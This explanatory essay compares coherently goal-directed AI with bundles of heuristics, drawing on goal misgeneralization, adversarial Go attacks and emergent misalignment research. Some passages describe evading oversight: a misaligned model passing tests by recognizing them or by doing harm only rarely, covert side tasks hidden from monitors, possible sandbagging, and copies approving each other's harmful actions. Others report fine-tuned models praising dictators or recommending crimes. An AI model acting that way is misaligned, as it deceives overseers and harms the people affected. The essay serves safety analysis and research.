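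Whether a model has become more consistent can depend on the measure used. If an agent's success rate on a programming test rises from 50% to 90%, its behaviour becomes more consistent, with outcome consistency rising from 0 to 0.64, but its errors become less consistent, with error-incoherence rising from 0.5 to 0.9. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score also covers things such as running costs and whether an agent copes with reworded instructions, so this finding isn't directly about goals.

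We would learn more about goals by finding out why particular attempts fail. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that chooses badly despite having all the relevant information. It proposes repeating failed attempts with a reminder just before the crucial decision, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that remained after both changes would be the most likely to come from the agent's values. The author expects the reminder to fix most failures on long tasks, but hasn't run the test.

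## Why a heuristic bundle may be more or less dangerous than a coherent optimizer

Failures that come from an agent's values are not necessarily worse than other failures, such as losing track of a file, even though an agent that wants the wrong thing will keep causing the same harm on purpose. How much harm either kind does depends on how often the agent fails, how bad each failure is, whether its failures happen together, and whether anyone can find the problem first. A coherent optimizer does worse on some of these factors, and a bundle of heuristics does worse on others.

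### A mouse that wants all the cheese

Suppose a family buys a robot mouse to pick up cheese that people drop on the kitchen floor, but the manufacturer forgot to limit its goal to cheese on the floor. A mouse that only follows smells will bump against the fridge until its battery runs out. A mouse that searches for plans will work out how to open the door. If the family tapes the door shut, it will look for scissors or wait until someone makes a sandwich. Every mouse from the factory has the same goal, so the planning mice will also take cheese from fridges in other homes.

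*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent that pursues a wrong goal with its skills intact may be more dangerous than one that loses its skills. The skilled agent can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while the unskilled one can only cause accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that better capabilities could make AI systems more effective both at pursuing wrong goals and at deceiving the people who oversee them.

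A goal can also be wrong without being very dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Such a system is misaligned, but we would need much stronger misalignment to conclude that it threatens humanity. That seems right if the system values everything else roughly as people do, though a maximizer that cared only about green tea would be more worrying.

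In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model acts mostly as a single, broadly consistent bad agent. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves like several agents, and only certain situations bring out a bad one. Anthropic considers the coherent kind more severe. A coherently misaligned model is more likely to be acting on its bad goal when a rare opportunity arises, such as a chance to undermine important research. It can also take a small step in one conversation that makes a larger one possible later.

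### Skills without restraints

The mouse with 300 rules can gnaw through cardboard. Suppose another of its rules stops it from gnawing anything white, which protects the laboratory's electric cables because they are all white. In a house with black cables, the mouse can still gnaw just as well, but the rule no longer protects the cables. Even a thousand tests in the laboratory would not have revealed this problem. A search for bad goals would also have missed it, because the mouse has no goal of cutting cables.

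Unpredictable behaviour can do a great deal of harm without any intent, as when a driver turns the steering wheel at random on a motorway. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an entity applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. By that formula, a system with 10 units of capability that uses a fifth of them coherently would be less effective than a fully coherent system with 3 units. This is a reason to doubt that an incoherent system would win a long struggle for power. But it gives little reassurance about accidents, which need no sustained effort, and Sohl-Dickstein has called losing control of many "hot messes" a worryingly plausible scenario.

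A coherent optimizer with the right goal could be the safest system. It would leave a black cable alone, provided its world model included what cables do. It would also have a reason to look for its own mistakes and to ask when it was unsure what people wanted. A bundle of only good heuristics would have nothing to guide it when none of them applied. But people who want the benefits of an optimizer have to find out whether its goal is the right one.

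### Ten thousand new situations

Suppose we are about to release one of two systems into 10,000 situations unlike those in its training. All the numbers here are invented.

System A is a coherent optimizer. There is a 95% chance that it has the right goal, in which case it does no harm. There is a 5% chance that it has a wrong goal, in which case it does harm in 90% of situations. System B is a bundle of heuristics that has a 2% chance of misfiring in each situation, independently of the others, and does harm whenever it misfires.

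| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 0.05 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 450 | 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 |
| Chance of no harm at all | 95% | Practically zero |
| Likely number of harms | 0, or about 9,000 if the goal is wrong | Between about 160 and 240 |

On average, A does more than twice as much harm as B. A's average is 450 harms, but the actual number will almost certainly not be close to that, because A has a large chance of doing none and a small chance of doing about 9,000.

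The choice between A and B should depend on how severe the harms are. If each one is a mistaken payment of $100, B costs less on average. If even a single harm would be irreparable, A is safer, because it has a 95% chance of causing none, while B is almost certain to cause at least one. If we could recover from a thousand harms but not from several thousand, B is safer, because A has a 5% chance of causing more than we could recover from, and B has almost no chance of doing so.

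Independent failures also make B easier to supervise. Suppose a second copy of B has to approve every action, and harm occurs only if both copies misfire. The expected number of harms falls from 200 to 0.02 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 4. If A's goal were wrong, a second copy of A would share that goal and have reason to approve the harmful actions. Anthropic makes a similar point about real models, saying that agents that rarely misbehave can help supervise other agents, provided that their failures are independent.

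That condition is hard to meet. Two copies of the gnawing mouse lack the same restraint, so both will gnaw through the same black cable. If B misfires because of some feature of the situation, the second copy will misfire too, and we will still have 200 harms. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 situations contain the feature and a 98% chance that none do. The average is still 200 harms, but B's harms now happen all together or not at all, as A's do.

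### A hundred tests

Now suppose we can test each system in 100 of these new situations before releasing it. B passes all 100 tests with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the tests could easily miss it. If A has a wrong goal and acts on it as usual, it passes them all with a probability of 0.1¹⁰⁰, so the tests should almost always catch it. A clean record would leave considerable doubt about any bundle whose failure rate we didn't already know, because a system that misfires 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing every test.

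The comparison changes if a bad A can recognize a test and behave well until it is over. If every bad version of A would do this, a clean record leaves the chance of a wrong goal at 5%. If half of them would, a clean record lowers that chance only to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95) = 2.6%.

A coherent optimizer with a bad goal might avoid detection by rarely doing harm. If it did harm in only one situation in 1,000, it would have about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests. Over 10,000 situations, it would still do harm about ten times, and it could choose the situations where harm would most advance its goal.

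Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out covert tasks. In one set of tests, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, while earlier models almost never succeeded. In another set, the model had to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Without an obvious source of randomness, all the models tested stopped taking the action altogether. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably couldn't carry out complex covert tasks reliably, though it couldn't rule out that the model had done badly on purpose.

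System B's failures are scattered, but a real bundle might have a single narrow failure that is much harder to find. A model that misbehaves only under one unusual combination of circumstances can pass nearly every test without deception, because it does behave well in the situations those tests cover. Anthropic therefore considers its tests better evidence about coherent misalignment than about narrow, context-dependent misalignment. For the narrow kind, it relies more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring.

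*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains how Anthropic later combined these considerations. For each kind of misalignment, the company considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe misalignment that is pervasive and undiscovered "very unlikely", but says the company is only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Anthropic is more confident about containing context-dependent misalignment, but accepts that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

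Much of this assessment depends on the claim that models have little ability to act covertly. If they could hide misbehaviour well, the fact that nobody had seen any would mean much less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, but the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight.

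The risk is also likely to grow as models improve. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that more capable models are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, and better able to cause harm if they do. People will also use them more, give them greater access and supervise them less. This wider use makes bundles more dangerous too, because a 2% failure rate matters much more in a system that runs a hospital than in one that drafts emails.

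### Two world models that fit the same patients

Even if we knew that a coherent agent had a good goal, we might not be able to predict what it would do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, say, a pill and an injection. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, and it has the exact success rate of each treatment in the present population.

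Blood pressure affects recovery, and so do other things that nobody records. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which doctors can't tell apart except by blood pressure:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with the pill? | Recovers with the injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | No | Yes |
| 2 | High | No | Yes |
| 3 | High | Yes | No |
| 4 | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | High | No | No |

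The pill cures 40% of patients and the injection 60%, so the AI prefers the injection. Now suppose everyone starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with normal blood pressure, so the old data don't show how they will respond.

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit all the old data. In the first, the injection now cures types 3 and 5, and the pill cures none of the three types. In the second, the pill cures all three and the injection cures none.

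| | Pill | Injection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, in both models | 40% | 60% | Injection |
| After it, in the first model | 20% | 80% | Injection |
| After it, in the second model | 80% | 40% | Pill |

An AI would have behaved the same way until now with either world model. It would pursue the same goal perfectly in both cases, but the two models would now lead it to recommend opposite treatments. Someone who had only watched its behaviour could not know which treatment it would choose.

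Bellot and colleagues also proved when observers can rule out a choice. In the example, 40% of patients already had normal blood pressure. The injection cured all of them and the pill cured half, so they add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the injection's overall lead. Among the other 60%, either treatment could cure everyone while the other cures no one, so the overall lead could be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, observers can't rule out either treatment.

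If 80% of patients had already had normal blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them, the known lead would have been 0.4. The remaining patients could have reduced it by at most 0.2, so a coherent AI would certainly have chosen the injection. When the AI knows nothing else about a patient, we can rule out the worse treatment exactly when:

(share of patients already in the new condition) × (the better treatment's lead among them) > (share of all other patients)

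Past behaviour is a better guide when the new condition was already common. We can also narrow the range by observing the AI in several environments or by learning more about what causes what. However, if we know that something has changed how patients' blood pressure is determined, but not what the change is, no amount of past behaviour rules out either treatment.

### Without the assumption of coherence

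The theorem assumes that the AI's choices follow a world model, that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the old environment, that the AI always picks what the model rates best, and that observers know its goal. Bellot and colleagues also examine what happens when some of these assumptions hold only approximately:

- If the AI's probabilities for the old environment may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance), the possible range for the injection's lead widens from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.55 and 0.88.
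- If the AI has its own idea of health, and we know only that it counts at least 90% of the patients who recover as healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, so we can't rule out anything.
- If the AI ignores small differences, we can rule out a treatment only when the other is better by more than the AI might overlook. In the example with 80% of patients, the injection leads by at least 0.2, but an AI that overlooks differences of up to 0.25 might still choose the pill.

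A bundle of heuristics may not satisfy any of these assumptions, even approximately. It might contain a lot of information about the effects of treatments without using it to choose between them. Then we couldn't rule out that it would choose the pill, even if every world model that fitted the data favoured the injection. For example, the bundle might include a rule that had never applied before, for giving the pill to anyone who takes another drug.

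An agent without coherence isn't guaranteed to avoid choices it has reason to think are worse, but we may still be able to predict it by finding out what its heuristics are. A bundle whose only rule is "give the injection" will keep giving the injection after patients start taking the second drug. If the second world model is true, the bundle will cure 40% of them when it could have cured 80%, but anyone who knew the rule could have predicted its choice. To predict the coherent AI's choice, we would have to find out what it believes about combinations of patient and treatment that nobody has yet seen.

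## Experiments on goals and competence in unfamiliar situations

Researchers have tested trained systems in situations unlike those in their training, using a video game, mazes, the board game Go and language models. They usually know neither the system's beliefs nor its rules. In each case we can ask whether the system was still skilled, whether its behaviour was still directed at one outcome, and whether observers could have predicted what it did.

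### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

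The reward was correct, and the agents had earned it reliably in training. But an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved identically in those levels to one that just ran to the right, so nobody could have told from the training record which kind these were. They might also have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level. To check, the researchers built levels where the character could pass through that wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right.

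The agent's network has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

Success rates can make such an agent look better than it is. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A comparison agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent may have done slightly better because it was more skilled at staying alive.

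Varying the coin's position during training helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to collect them wherever they were placed.

But a few exceptions won't always be enough. Suppose the coin is away from the end in only one training level in 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin may lose the entire reward in that level, but this lowers its average reward by at most 0.1%, so training that maximizes the average does very little to change the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes training agents to do well in the level where they fall furthest short of the best possible result. It proves that coming close to this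 target protects against goal misgeneralization, even when exceptions are so rare that an agent can misgeneralize and still come close to the best average reward.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments produced behaviour that is harder to describe as pursuing a goal. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. The hypothesis that the agent wants keys predicts the first habit fairly well, but the second looks more like a heuristic for moving towards anything shaped like a key.

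### A corner and a piece of cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During one network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, investigated what determined which way it went.

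They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some junction. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always bet on the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4% using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese
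- the number of steps from the junction to the cheese.

The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese affected how strongly the cheese attracted the mouse, even when the number of steps was the same. Suppose two pieces of cheese are both 20 steps from the junction, but one is just behind a wall and the other is on the far side of the maze. The one behind the wall attracts the mouse more. A planner that sought the cheese and counted steps would treat them alike. The cheese's influence on the mouse therefore depends on context, as shard theory would predict.

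Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. In a layer about halfway through, they found that 11 of the 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, had high values at the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

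The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. When they set a number in one cheese channel to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that number's position. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the top right.

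These results help place the network on Carlsmith's scale from clean to messy goal-directedness. The mouse's destination is partly separate from its skill at getting there, since one edit can change where it goes without any retraining. But the network has several overlapping signals for the cheese and a separate attraction to the corner, rather than a single component that sets its goal. Mini and colleagues found that they could weaken the cheese signals and strengthen the attraction to the corner at the same time, without the two changes interfering with each other.

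Varied training was less effective here than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that networks still relied on location unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training. Observers who knew about CoinRun could have guessed that the corner would attract the mouse, but not that cheese behind a wall would attract it more than cheese an equally long walk away.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go

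KataGo, a Go program with the same basic design as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo.

Their first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked this with an extra rule, and that attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained another attacker against the protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It also beat the unprotected version:

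| Positions KataGo's search visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 visits per move, and a search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker loses to amateurs. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

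KataGo chose moves in these games that its network and search rated highly, but those ratings were badly wrong. Nothing suggests that it had stopped playing to win. In the puzzles, Leela's network found a winning sacrifice and then discarded it, whereas KataGo's network seems not to detect the danger at all. KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local rule to judge whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. If so, a single bad heuristic can make an otherwise excellent search fail, even when it has a great deal of time.

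The developer began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- Training on known ring positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.
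- Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The defender learned to beat each old attacker, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.
- A different kind of network. KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program of this kind, and it lost 78% of its games against a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

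The last result shows that KataGo's type of network isn't the only cause, though the new network might have learned a similar local rule. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that several attacks with different names were all ring attacks. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but training on one variant gave the programs limited protection against the next.

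KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary opponents rarely created positions that exposed it, so it didn't show up in KataGo's record against them. After 2022, observers could reasonably expect some ring attack to succeed, but they couldn't easily predict which one.

### From insecure code to unrelated questions

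In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a similar surprise in language models. They gave models further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes models that fantasized about world domination or chose Hitler as a dinner guest.

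How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

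The teaching example suggests that the models learned something about the kind of assistant that would write insecure code. Writing it for a security class is helpful, while adding it to someone's program without warning is malicious or careless. But this comparison may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's tests on a smaller Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

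Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

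The models could still give sensible, fluent answers. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent. This shows that basic language skills survive, but it is weaker evidence about whether models remain as good at difficult tasks.

### Why independent heuristics don't explain it

Suppose a language model were a set of independent heuristics, some for writing code and others for choosing dinner guests. Training on code would change only the first group, much as teaching the mouse with 300 rules to gnaw badly would not change how it swims. If some changes did spread by accident, we would expect unrelated mistakes, so it would be a strange coincidence if they made the model praise dictators, recommend crimes and give dangerous medical advice.

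A shared part of the network would explain the pattern better. Wang and colleagues looked for one by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. A tool split this activity into about 2.1 million "features", each a direction in the network's internal numbers. They found ten features that strongly affected misalignment. The one with the largest effect was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

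In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in open-weight models. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a helpful counterpart, an "assistant persona" feature that becomes less active in misaligned models. Strengthening it reduced their misalignment score to below 1%.

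Nadaf looked for a shared structure in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers after being told that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences overlapped substantially across four unrelated subjects. Removing this shared component throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. But removing the shared component also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may partly explain why misalignment fell. Adding the component to the original model provides clearer evidence, because it raised misalignment to as much as 45.4% without any fine-tuning.

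### Why one fixed objective doesn't explain it either

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three fine-tuned models gave answers that met its criterion for misalignment in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of attempts at questions unrelated to their fine-tuning. A model with the single objective of harming people should pursue it fairly steadily, so we would expect higher rates.

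Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked models the same 350 questions ten times. For all six of their fine-tuned models, the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in ten attempts was higher than the share that got one in a single attempt. We would expect this if chance partly determined whether an answer was harmful. For example, if each answer had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, at least one of ten answers would be harmful 89% of the time.

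An agent with one goal can vary its behaviour when its options serve that goal equally well, as the mouse did when it chose randomly between two doors. Harmless answers, however, serve a goal of harming someone less well than harmful ones do. A model might hide such a goal by behaving well most of the time, but then it would have little reason to praise dictators openly in its other answers.

The models also describe themselves inconsistently. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, always chose the aligned description, even though they gave many harmful answers. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an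 alternative, it recognized its harmless answers 97% of the time but its very harmful ones only 14% of the time.

The type of misalignment also varies with the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens several shared tendencies, each of which makes certain kinds of answer more likely in many contexts. This is closer to messy goal-directedness than to independent heuristics or a single objective.

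The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a misaligned GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found a similarly quick recovery in a Qwen model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the good answers in their training data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

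Few people would have predicted the original result from the training data, but researchers can now get some warning from a model's internal features. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Asking the model about itself is much less reliable, since some of the most harmful models in Weckauff and colleagues' study described themselves as aligned.

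| Case | Did skill survive? | Did behaviour still point at one outcome? | Could observers have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Yes. Agents still got past monsters and obstacles. | Mostly. They kept going right, though the critic's estimates favoured the wall. | Not from the training levels, where going right and seeking the coin looked the same. |
| Maze network | Mostly. The mouse still found its way to distant places. | No. It went to the cheese or towards the corner, depending on context. | Partly. Three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always betting on the cheese. |
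| Superhuman Go | Yes, except in a few kinds of position, especially those with large rings of stones. | Yes. KataGo kept playing to win, but misjudged who was winning. | Not from its ordinary games. After the first attack, observers could expect others like it. |
| Emergent misalignment | Mostly. Answers stayed fluent and coherent, but harder skills are less well tested. | No. Harmful tendencies spread across subjects, but answers to the same question varied. | Not at first. Internal features later gave early warning in some tests. |
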